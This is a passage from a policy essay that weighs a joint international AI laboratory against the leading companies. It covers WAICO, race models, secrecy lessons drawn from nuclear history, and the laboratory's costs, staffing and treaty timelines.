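WAICO's stated purpose, to make AI benefit all humanity, closely resembles Flynn's. But its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to an existing partnership linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the agreement doesn't define the council chairperson's powers.

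China became the first country to ratify the agreement in November, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson said China would now push to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical co-operation and training for the global South. The council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could perhaps set up a research centre one day, but nothing in the announcements suggests China plans to put its own frontier work there.

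The US government seems to see WAICO as a rival bloc. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews.com, reports that in August officials in Washington were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. A draft letter is weak evidence of settled policy, but if the United States did force countries to choose, the world would move towards the two hostile blocs in the model without any of the joint work that was supposed to justify them.

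People inside the American companies appear to be more worried about the race than their government is. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The effort they propose is closest to verification work. The letter matters for a joint laboratory mainly because the signatories are among the people it would have to hire.

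Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require frontier companies to assess their models' risks and accept outside testers, including some working inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

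If it passed, such a law could bring a real gain by stopping American companies from undercutting one another on safety. It would do nothing by itself to hold back China, and because Chinese models are only some months behind, a wait of up to three months would use up a good part of the American lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. In the terms of the invented example, the heads of the leading companies say the race has become dangerous enough to slow down, but at least one influential person in the White House doesn't believe them.

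Britain hopes to get both powers to agree on something. It will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister presents the country as an honest broker. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

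- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK's AI Security Institute will also offer its expertise to other countries and publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Governments could accept all four aims without giving up any projects, which makes an agreement more likely but limits what it would achieve. Safety might improve if the independent checks were strict and applied everywhere, but the companies and countries would still be racing.

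None of these plans would have states build advanced AI together. Europe's EFAI laboratory would, but it includes neither the United States nor China, whose rivalry matters most. The G20 talks could still prepare the way for a larger agreement if they produced a shared count of advanced chips and large data centres. The United States and China could publish their figures on the same day, so neither would have to go first. Each would learn how far it could trust the other before giving up anything important.

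## Would a joint laboratory be less secretive than its rivals?

Flynn hoped that an organisation working for the common good would keep fewer secrets than companies and national programmes. If it did, outsiders could check its work and other governments would have less reason to fear it. But the answer may depend on the type of information, since a laboratory could publish its voting rules and safety tests while guarding its model weights more closely than any company.

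### Why a shared purpose might mean fewer secrets

The argument has five steps:

1. A company hides its work because competitors would copy it and take its customers.
2. A state hides its work because a rival's armed forces could use it.
3. An organisation that shares its gains has no customers or military advantage to lose, so neither motive applies to it.
4. Its members pay for the work and have to defend the cost at home, so they must be able to see it.
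5. Governments fear what they cannot see, so visible work gives rivals less reason to race.

The worry that secrecy causes fear is much older than the debate about AI. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American proposal behind the Baruch Plan, warned in 1946 that secret national work on atomic energy would be a constant source of fear and friction. It proposed replacing that work with developments "known to the world".

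The weakest step is the third, because people also keep secrets for reasons other than profit and military advantage. In spring 1939 a group of physicists saw that uranium research might lead to a bomb, and tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions. This self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete, according to *Scientists with a secret* in Physics Today. The physicists had no product to protect and their profession valued free publication, but they thought the knowledge was dangerous. A common-good laboratory might keep a dangerous model secret for the same reason.

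A joint laboratory could also be open to its member governments but closed to the public. If nine governments had full access and the laboratory told no one else anything, it would be more open than a national programme, but citizens of other countries would notice little difference.

### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

Bostrom examined these questions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, and thanks Flynn for help with several parts of it. The paper's conclusions differ by type of information:

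| Openness about | What outsiders would learn | Bostrom's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and governance | What the project is for and how it makes decisions | Generally good, because it builds trust |
| Safety methods | How the project assesses risks and controls its AI | Clearly good, unless it gives away too much else |
| Capabilities | What the AI can do and what the project expects next | Mixed, because it helps people prepare but may intensify the race |
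| Science and source code | How to build the AI | Mostly good at an early stage, dangerous close to superintelligence |

Bostrom's main worry about sharing science and code is that it narrows the gap between competitors. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs another six months to make it safe. If many others have the same algorithms, at least one will probably go ahead without the safety work and take the lead. The careful developer would also fall behind if it adopted a safety measure that made its AI much slower. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might still favour openness, because nearly 1% of them die each year and faster progress might save some.

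The same worry applies even more strongly to model weights, which Bostrom does not discuss separately. Developers who share only algorithms still differ in how much compute and data they have, but a competitor with the finished weights does not need to repeat the training.

One argument for sharing safety methods is that a team can deceive itself about its AI's safety for longer than about its capabilities. If the team overestimates what the AI can do, it will soon see the AI fail at the task, but it may not discover that it has overestimated the AI's safety until something goes badly wrong. Outsiders can therefore help more with safety than with capabilities. They may also care more about safety, since they don't profit from the product. Bostrom notes that an unusually altruistic and careful group might be an exception, because outsiders might care less about safety than it does. But most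 groups think they are such a group, and a laboratory founded for the common good would be especially likely to think so.

Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it also helps a government see when to take control of a project. A joint laboratory might face this risk from its own host country. If it announced that its AI could soon automate most military planning, the host would know when the data centres on its territory were most worth seizing.

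Openness about aims can reduce the pressure to race. A developer that expects to benefit even if someone else wins has less reason to put speed before safety. Bostrom therefore suggests that developers own shares in one another, start joint research ventures or pledge to develop advanced AI only for the common good.

But a promise to be open gives little assurance if the developer can withdraw it. Bostrom points out that a project could publish freely at first and become secretive as superintelligence approached. This would avoid most of the danger, but the early openness would be little evidence of whether the project would share its gains. Bostrom's example of a company with openness in its brand was OpenAI, which now keeps the weights of its best models secret. A joint laboratory could make a stronger promise by putting it in a treaty. CERN's duty to publish is in its convention, which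 members can change only unanimously.

### What happens when competitors know each other's strength

In the race model, teams give up safety for speed, and their enmity (e) measures how much each minds a rival's success. The disaster rates for merged and separate teams are for the case where no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues also look at what happens when teams know how capable they are.

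If each of n teams knows only its own capability x, weak teams take the most risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. Each team's level of safety is:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

If all capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as much care as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety (s = 1) if the gap is at least e. With e = 0.4, the leader's safety is only 0.25 if the gap is 0.1, but complete if the gap is 0.4.

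The formulas give the following chances of disaster. A higher μ means that skill matters more and risk-taking matters less.

| Teams | e | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In the model, the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But AI companies already know how good their own models are, so the last two columns matter most for them. Making capabilities public reduces the danger when skill counts for little and the teams are not too hostile, but it can double the danger when skill counts for more, as in the last row. Bostrom cites the model as a reason to think that transparency about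 capabilities would make the race worse. That is true if the teams start out knowing nothing, but not always if they already know their own capabilities.

A joint laboratory that made its members less hostile might therefore be able to reveal its capabilities more safely than today's companies can. It would need to reduce the hostility first, because revealing them while rivals were still very hostile could make things worse. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, but their model leaves out this effect, which is one of the main reasons to share information. For example, two governments that wanted to agree on a limit would need to know roughly what each other's AI could do.

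### CERN's rule on publication

CERN is good evidence that states can run an open laboratory. Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. CERN's council must also publish an annual report and audited accounts, so outsiders can follow its spending as well as its research. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, similarly declares that people may use its results only for peaceful purposes and for the benefit of all humanity.

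CERN can easily keep its promise to do no military work because armies have little use for its physics. A joint AI laboratory could make the same promise and refuse all military contracts, but it could still produce something armies want, since a model that finds weaknesses in hospital software can also find them in an enemy's software.

CERN's members also kept the right to their own secrets. Article III calls for them to exchange scientific information, but no member has to share any information it thinks would harm its security if shared. This hardly affects CERN's work, because CERN does not need its members' secrets to study particles. A joint AI laboratory that combined national programmes would need to know how those programmes trained their models, and a similar clause would let members withhold this kind of information.

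### How allies stopped sharing nuclear secrets

Nuclear weapons research is closer to frontier AI in this respect, and Britain and the United States tried to share it. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which set out how the two countries would work together on the bomb. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the agreement's rules on information. Scientists in both countries who worked on the same part of the research would exchange ideas fully, but the countries would share information on the design and operation of large plants only if it helped to finish the bomb as soon as possible.

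The arrangement did not last long after the war. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries ended it. Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the agreement, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada promised "full and effective cooperation". Britain took this to include help with building reactors to make plutonium, but Truman replied that it covered only basic science.

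In August 1946 the United States passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which barred American officials from exchanging information with any other country on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act defined "restricted data" to include information on making nuclear fuel and using it for power, as well as on weapons. Anyone who passed on such data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also stated that the free exchange of ideas was essential to scientific progress, and it let the new Atomic Energy Commission release data when this was safe.

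Congress became more cautious after the public learned in February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. One of its members was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal. Brown notes that the relevant section of the bill was originally titled "Dissemination of Information" and was renamed "Control of Information".

In January 1947 Britain secretly started its own nuclear weapons programme. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that the country could not accept an American monopoly. A year later Britain, the United States and Canada agreed to exchange information in nine areas, but the United States shared less than Britain wanted. Hopes of a joint programme ended in February 1950, when the authorities exposed Klaus Fuchs, a leading physicist in the British programme, as a spy who had given the Soviet Union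 secrets from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. Britain and the United States did not reach a lasting agreement on nuclear co-operation until 1958, six years after Britain had tested its own bomb.

This history supports the idea that secrecy encourages others to compete, since even Britain, a close ally, built its own bomb after the United States shut it out. Britain might have wanted one anyway, because Bevin was also thinking about national prestige. But the history also supports the fear of leaks, because May and Fuchs both got access to the secrets through the partnership. It also suggests that a shared purpose may not last, since the two countries had worked together to beat a common enemy, but within a year of victory they disagreed about what they had promised each other.

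### Could something else do the work of secrecy?

Robert Oppenheimer, one of the experts behind the American proposal of 1946, thought that international control had to depend on something other than secrecy. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the plan concentrated on uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it, however much they knew. An international authority that controlled the uranium could therefore let more of the science become public.

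Oppenheimer's group divided American knowledge into categories to be released in stages. Delegates to the first talks would get enough theory to understand the proposals, the authority would get practical knowledge as it took on each job, and research on weapons might come much later. But according to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the group also warned that releasing information too cautiously might prevent the authority "from ever coming to life".

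For AI, the closest equivalent of uranium is the supply of advanced chips. If states controlled that supply well, a laboratory could publish more of its science, because few people would have enough compute to train a dangerous model from a description. Chip controls would do much less to replace secrecy about weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a thief with a copy might need only a small fraction of the laboratory's compute.

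### Theft, leaks and the number of members

Any frontier laboratory, whoever owned it, would have to assume that foreign intelligence services wanted its weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare detailed plans for the theft of its weights, as well as plans for military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power. MacAskill's plan for a coalition of democracies, published by Forethought, defines a "secure" model as one that even a state cannot steal through a cyberattack. That is a much stricter standard than a university or CERN has to meet.

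The plan would also use secrecy to share power. If technically feasible, at least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the divided weights. One standard method hides the encryption key in a polynomial of degree five, a curve that six points fully determine, and gives each founder one point. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, while five together learn nothing about it. This protects the stored copies, but a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief or the host government could try to take them then.

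Adding members can make leaks more likely. Suppose each member with access has an independent 2% chance, an invented figure, of leaking the weights in a given year. With nine members, the yearly chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, and with 30 it is about 45%. But the risk depends more on how many people have access than on how many members the laboratory has. A company with thousands of employees from dozens of countries already has many possible leakers. A laboratory with 100 members could limit access to a few hundred screened researchers.

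Hausenloy and colleagues would let only a minority of members see into their exclusive laboratory, because they accept that including more countries may make it less secure. This would reduce leaks, but most members would have to trust a programme they could not see into, so the claim that members must be able to see what they pay for would not hold for them.

An exclusive laboratory would also have the strongest reason for secrecy. Today a country can buy access to several companies' models or download a slightly weaker one. If one laboratory had the only legal models above a certain level, stealing from it would be the quickest way for an outsider to catch up, and a single leak could end its monopoly. But a monopoly would have fewer sites to protect and no competitor forcing it to hurry, so it could adopt slow and expensive security measures. Forethought lists easier protection of the weights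 among the reasons for a monopoly. The laboratory might be safer from theft than today's companies, but it would achieve this by being more secretive.

### How much more it could disclose than companies do now

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but they say much less about how their leaders settle disagreements over a risky release. A joint laboratory could publish its voting rules, its budget and the reasons for its main decisions without helping anyone copy its AI. It would have to keep some details of security and negotiations private, but otherwise the objections about theft and dangerous knowledge hardly apply to this kind of openness.

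Governments now require companies to disclose some of their safety work, so a joint laboratory would have to disclose more than that to be less secretive than its rivals. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage serious risks. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks, with reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

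A joint laboratory might accidentally be more secretive than its rivals, because immunity from local courts could stop a state from enforcing its disclosure law against the laboratory. The founding treaty would therefore need to require the laboratory to publish its safety methods and report incidents, preferably to an inspector who did not work for it. The case for openness about safety is strong, and a common-good laboratory would have fewer reasons than a company to resist it. The laboratory would still have to withhold safety research that also made models much more capable, and tests that gave instructions for causing harm.

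Outsiders sometimes learn what a company's unreleased models can do only when it announces a result, as with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). This lets a regulator learn what a model can do without the company having to tell its competitors.

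A joint laboratory could give all its members the same kind of access. It could also tell outside governments, on agreed dates, which broad thresholds its models had crossed, without explaining how. This seems better than complete secrecy or full publication, because it would help governments prepare and reduce the risk of surprise. But if a hostile rival was close behind, even a broad announcement might make it hurry.

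Secrecy about weights is likely to increase, whoever builds the models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. It also quotes an unnamed US official who calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers consider it one factor among several. Distillation can let rivals copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. A joint laboratory that offered its models to poor countries would face the same problem, and might have to limit how many questions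 users could ask or how much detail they received.

China has also begun to protect its technology. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft rules cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not offering them to foreigners through websites and apps, and they exempt technology that is already public. If China adopts them, its companies may need permission to take their best models to a laboratory in another country. American officials would probably be just as reluctant to let their own companies' best models go abroad.

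A joint laboratory at the frontier would probably be more secretive about its model weights than some of its rivals. Several Chinese companies let anyone download their models, but a laboratory that feared misuse could not safely do the same with its most powerful systems. It could release older models once similarly capable ones were freely available, since withholding its own would no longer protect anyone.

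## Could a joint laboratory keep up with the leading companies?

A joint laboratory could probably afford to train a frontier model. Finding the money year after year, and getting started before the companies had moved far ahead, would be harder. AI chips last about four years, whereas CERN took nearly eight years to get from the first proposal to its first accelerator, and its largest machine took 26.

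### Money and chips

The most detailed budget is in the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, which costs the European design for a laboratory that would develop trustworthy AI. The total is €31.5 billion over three years:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment for 470 megawatts (MW) of computing | €6.5 billion |
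| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other running costs | €1 billion |

Each superchip contains two AI processors, and each processor is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. The laboratory would therefore have the equivalent of about 1 million H100s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's AI laboratory 1 million. These figures, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), have wide margins of error. But they suggest that if the European laboratory had opened in 2026, as its designers hoped, it would have had about as much compute as Meta, the fourth-largest developer, had at the end of 2025.

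The budget may also be too low. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about the same computing capacity as the proposed laboratory and needs 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations assumes €14 million per megawatt for buildings and equipment, so the extra 354 MW would add about €5 billion.

Companies now spend far more than this. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is almost as much as the European laboratory would spend on everything in a year. In November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in a single offering, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is more than twice the laboratory's three-year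 budget. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' expected investment in AI for the year at nearly $700 billion.

These totals overstate what a laboratory would have to match, because companies also use their compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, and a laboratory that sold nothing to the public could do without most of the customer share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. The record cost of a single run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The European budget could pay for dozens of such runs.

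A joint laboratory that stayed a step behind the leading companies could skip many failed experiments if it knew what had worked, so it might reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost. But the companies now publish much less about what works than they used to, and a laboratory that wanted to lead would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

The laboratory would also have to keep buying chips. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of a chip at four years, so members would have to spend much of the €25 billion for data centres again about every four years. Epoch AI has modelled a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion to build. Its annual cost is about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. CERN, by contrast, has used its largest collider since 2008.

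Rich countries could afford this. The eight founders of MacAskill's proposed coalition other than the United States have a combined economy of very roughly $20 trillion a year, so matching OpenAI's $50 billion would take about 0.25% of their income. But governments have offered nothing like that for a single laboratory. When the EU announced €50 billion of public money for AI in February 2025, a critic told Science|Business that none of it was new.

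### People

An average staff cost of €500,000 would be extraordinary for a public body, but it may not be enough to compete for researchers. Anthropic's revenue is about $14 million per employee and OpenAI's is about $6.5 million, so either company could easily double the laboratory's offer to a researcher it badly wanted.

Access to compute attracts researchers as well as pay. Many academics left for companies because they wanted to test ideas at a scale that universities could not afford, so a laboratory with compute equivalent to a million H100s would have more than its mission to offer. CERN can recruit particle physicists partly because nobody else has a comparable machine. A joint AI laboratory would have the same advantage only if it were exclusive.

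Governments can also make hiring harder than it needs to be. Petropoulos and colleagues point to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, which chose restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements. The EU's AI Office struggled to recruit a lead scientific adviser. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, did much better because it bypassed the usual red tape, so the rules seem to be more of a problem than public employment itself.

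### How long CERN took

CERN was set up quickly by the standards of treaty organisations. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, according to CERN's *Origins*. Two years later, governments adopted a resolution to create one, and within two months eleven countries had set up a provisional council. They gave it 18 months to write a convention, as CERN's *Where did it all begin?* recounts.

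The council started work more than two years before the convention took effect in September 1954. At its first meeting, in May 1952, it put a physicist in charge of planning the first accelerator and asked governments to offer sites by the end of July. It chose Geneva in October, and the accelerator started up in 1957.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) took much longer. Scientists launched the project at a symposium in 1984, and research began in March 2010. CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* describes how European physicists accepted the idea sooner than their governments did. In December 1994 the members agreed to build the collider in two stages to avoid enlarging CERN's budget, although the two-stage plan was largely impractical. Money from countries outside CERN, including Japan, India, Russia and Canada, then allowed the members to approve building it in a single stage in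 1996.

Construction was also delayed. Four suppliers went bankrupt, and hundreds of magnets were stored in car parks because a cooling line was late. Nine days after the collider started up in September 2008, a faulty connection between two magnets put it out of action for 14 months. Lyn Evans, the project leader, recalled that engineers had put the chance of failure at one in 10,000 for each joint. There were about 10,000 joints, so they should have expected about one failure.

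CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* gives the collider's construction cost as 4.3 billion Swiss francs, including CERN's share of the detectors and computing. That is about half of what Anthropic now spends on compute in three months. The collider's original budget was 2.6 billion francs, and Physics Masterclasses puts the overrun at roughly 500 million, which is modest for such an unusual machine.

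CERN took the lead in particle physics despite these delays, partly because the US Congress cancelled its main competitor, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. That machine would have been more powerful than CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A joint AI laboratory could rely on its competitors disappearing only if governments stopped the leading companies from developing advanced AI.

CERN's next machine, the proposed Future Circular Collider, may be harder to fund. It would cost about $19 billion, roughly half as much as one large AI data centre. CERN has been studying the project for more than a decade, and Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, reports that the scientific case is settled but the funding is not. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, criticised the cost in 2024.

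### ITER and the Human Brain Project

ITER is a fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together in France. Under its 2016 schedule, it would have produced its first plasma (the very hot gas in which fusion happens) in 2025. In July 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. They also said the delay would cost an extra €5 billion, a figure the members still had to review.

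The nine-year gap overstates the delay. The 2025 test would have been brief and at low energy, and ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called it "really rather symbolic" in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The machine that starts up in 2034 should be much more complete. A fairer measure is when ITER will begin using deuterium and tritium, the fuel for its main experiments. That date has slipped four years, from 2035 to 2039, according to ITER's *Press conference*.

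ITER had several problems at once. The American Nuclear Society lists the pandemic, the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before, and repairs. Nuclear Engineering International adds that engineers replaced the planned beryllium wall with a tungsten one, which raised immediate costs. Slides in *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2024) show that some key components would not have been ready for assembly before 2025 anyway.

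In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors estimated Europe's share of the bill at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than the previous estimate, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. Europe has committed nearly as much to this one scientific project as the AI laboratory's entire budget, but is paying over decades.

ITER's recent record is better. By July 2026 engineers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core, the sixth almost six months ahead of the new schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The partnership has also continued through a war, with Russia keeping a role despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports. Governments can evidently keep a joint project going while bitterly opposed on other matters, though fusion has given none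 of them a decisive advantage so far.

The EU launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with plans to spend about €1 billion over ten years, largely on simulating the brain in a computer. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter threatening to boycott the project because they thought its aims were too narrow and its management was poor. The project then changed its leadership structure. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain maps and research software, but no simulation of a whole human brain. Stix (2021) nevertheless names it alongside CERN as a possible model for joint AI research.

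Its leaders had committed a large budget to an approach that much of their field doubted. AI researchers disagree at least as much about how to make advanced AI safe. To avoid relying on one idea, the Centre for Future Generations would have the laboratory run three to ten research programmes at once. This is sensible, but ten equal programmes would have only 20,000 superchips each, so the laboratory would be much further behind the companies on any one approach.

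### What slows international projects down

ITER's members supply most of its parts themselves instead of paying cash, because they want their own companies to learn from the work. South Korea and Europe, for example, each made some of the nine sections of the reactor vessel. The central team does not hold many of the manufacturing contracts, so it cannot simply change supplier when a part is late or does not fit. This arrangement also makes it hard to work out what ITER costs. Barabaschi would not give Physics World a total.

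An AI laboratory could mostly avoid this problem, since its chips are standard products and members could pay in cash. But if each member contributed a data centre on its own territory, a similar problem would arise, because training is much less efficient when the chips are spread across a continent.

Governments also want jobs and contracts at home in proportion to what they pay. The Centre for Future Generations blames political compromises of this kind for scattering Europe's AI money, and cites a language-model programme in which 16 countries share less than €100 million. The EU's planned AI gigafactories show the same pressure, with 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries, covering 60 possible sites, according to Tom's Hardware. The EU now plans to support seven, and even the larger ones would have only 40,000 to 100,000 chips each (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build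 7 massive AI data centers*). A treaty could require the laboratory to hire on merit, buy from the best bidder and give members access to its results in return, though finance ministers might find that harder to defend at home than a new data centre.

Requiring unanimity causes delay because any member can hold out for a better deal. A joint laboratory could use majority votes for its budget, as CERN does for its research programmes. CERN's experience with the LHC suggests that majority voting helps only up to a point, since a council that can outvote its largest contributors still needs their money. Agreeing several years of funding at the start, with increases built in, might help more.

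Choosing a site can also delay the project. ITER's members were split between France and Japan from late 2003 until mid-2005, when Japan gave way in exchange for extra jobs, contracts and a related research centre. CERN had set a deadline and chosen Geneva within five months. An AI laboratory would probably find the choice harder than either did, because the host country could seize its data centres. Using sites in several countries would reduce that fear but make the laboratory somewhat less efficient.

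### Starting with what already exists

Supporters can reply that a joint laboratory could take over an existing company, or hire one as MacAskill proposes, and so begin with experienced staff, working software and a current model. It would then almost certainly be able to keep up at first. It would be harder to add international oversight without slowing the company down or losing its researchers to competitors.

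The laboratory could also rent its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google even though it develops AI itself. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Governments with enough money could therefore get a large share quickly, though demand already exceeds supply. The Centre for Future Generations warns that renting from foreign companies would leave Europe dependent on them and less secure. The laboratory might rent for its early research and move its most sensitive work to its own buildings later.

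If advanced AI development were banned elsewhere, the laboratory would no longer have to match the companies' spending, and even a pace like ITER's might be acceptable. But if the laboratory produced nothing useful for ten years, members would find it hard to keep defending the ban. Companies would still have the huge data centres they use to serve customers. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn some of these back to training, and a slow laboratory would be far behind almost at once.

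### If the treaty took three years

Suppose treaty talks begin in January 2027 and governments sign in January 2030. CERN's convention took about 15 months to come into force after governments signed it. Companies can now turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The timeline below allows two years for building the data centre and another year for experiments and training. In the faster version, a provisional council hires staff during the talks and rents compute as soon as governments sign.

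| Step | One after another | With a provisional council and rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Governments sign | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| The treaty takes effect | April 2031 | April 2031 |
| The laboratory has its compute | April 2033 | January 2030 |
| It finishes its first large model | April 2034 | January 2031 |

The provisional council would save more than three years, and the laboratory would finish its first model before the treaty took effect. Governments would have to pay for the work before their parliaments had ratified the treaty, but CERN's founders also started work before ratification.

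Even the faster version is slow compared with recent progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by 42 points during the talks and by about 100 before the slower laboratory finished its first model. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous best score by five points in November 2026.

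Compute raises the same problem. The total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, or nearly 16 times in three years, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If negotiators in 2027 planned to match the leading company's current compute, and that company's compute grew at the same rate, the laboratory would have about a sixteenth as much as the company if the treaty was signed three years later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have hardware worth $200 billion. A treaty could allow for this growth by setting the laboratory's compute as a share of the leading company's, instead of fixing a sum of money.

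These trends may not last. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it would grow nearly sixfold between July 2026 and January 2028, but Epoch AI's list of planned sites shows it growing only about 3.4 times. The largest cloud companies were also on course to invest more than their businesses bring in by the end of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. A slowdown would help the laboratory catch up, but progress could instead speed up if AI took over more of AI research.

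The timeline for Europe's gigafactories suggests that assuming three years of talks is not pessimistic. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025 and compared their scale to CERN's, according to The Good Lobby (2026). The Commission opened the competition in July 2026 and expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Companies will then have 18 months to build, so the first should open in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after the announcement, even though nobody had to negotiate a treaty.

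A joint laboratory would have to build better models than its members could get for free, though it would not have to match the best company. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber-security skills. If the gap is similar for other skills, a general-purpose model from a laboratory a year behind the frontier would be worse than one that anyone could download.

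## Who would control a joint laboratory, and for whose good?

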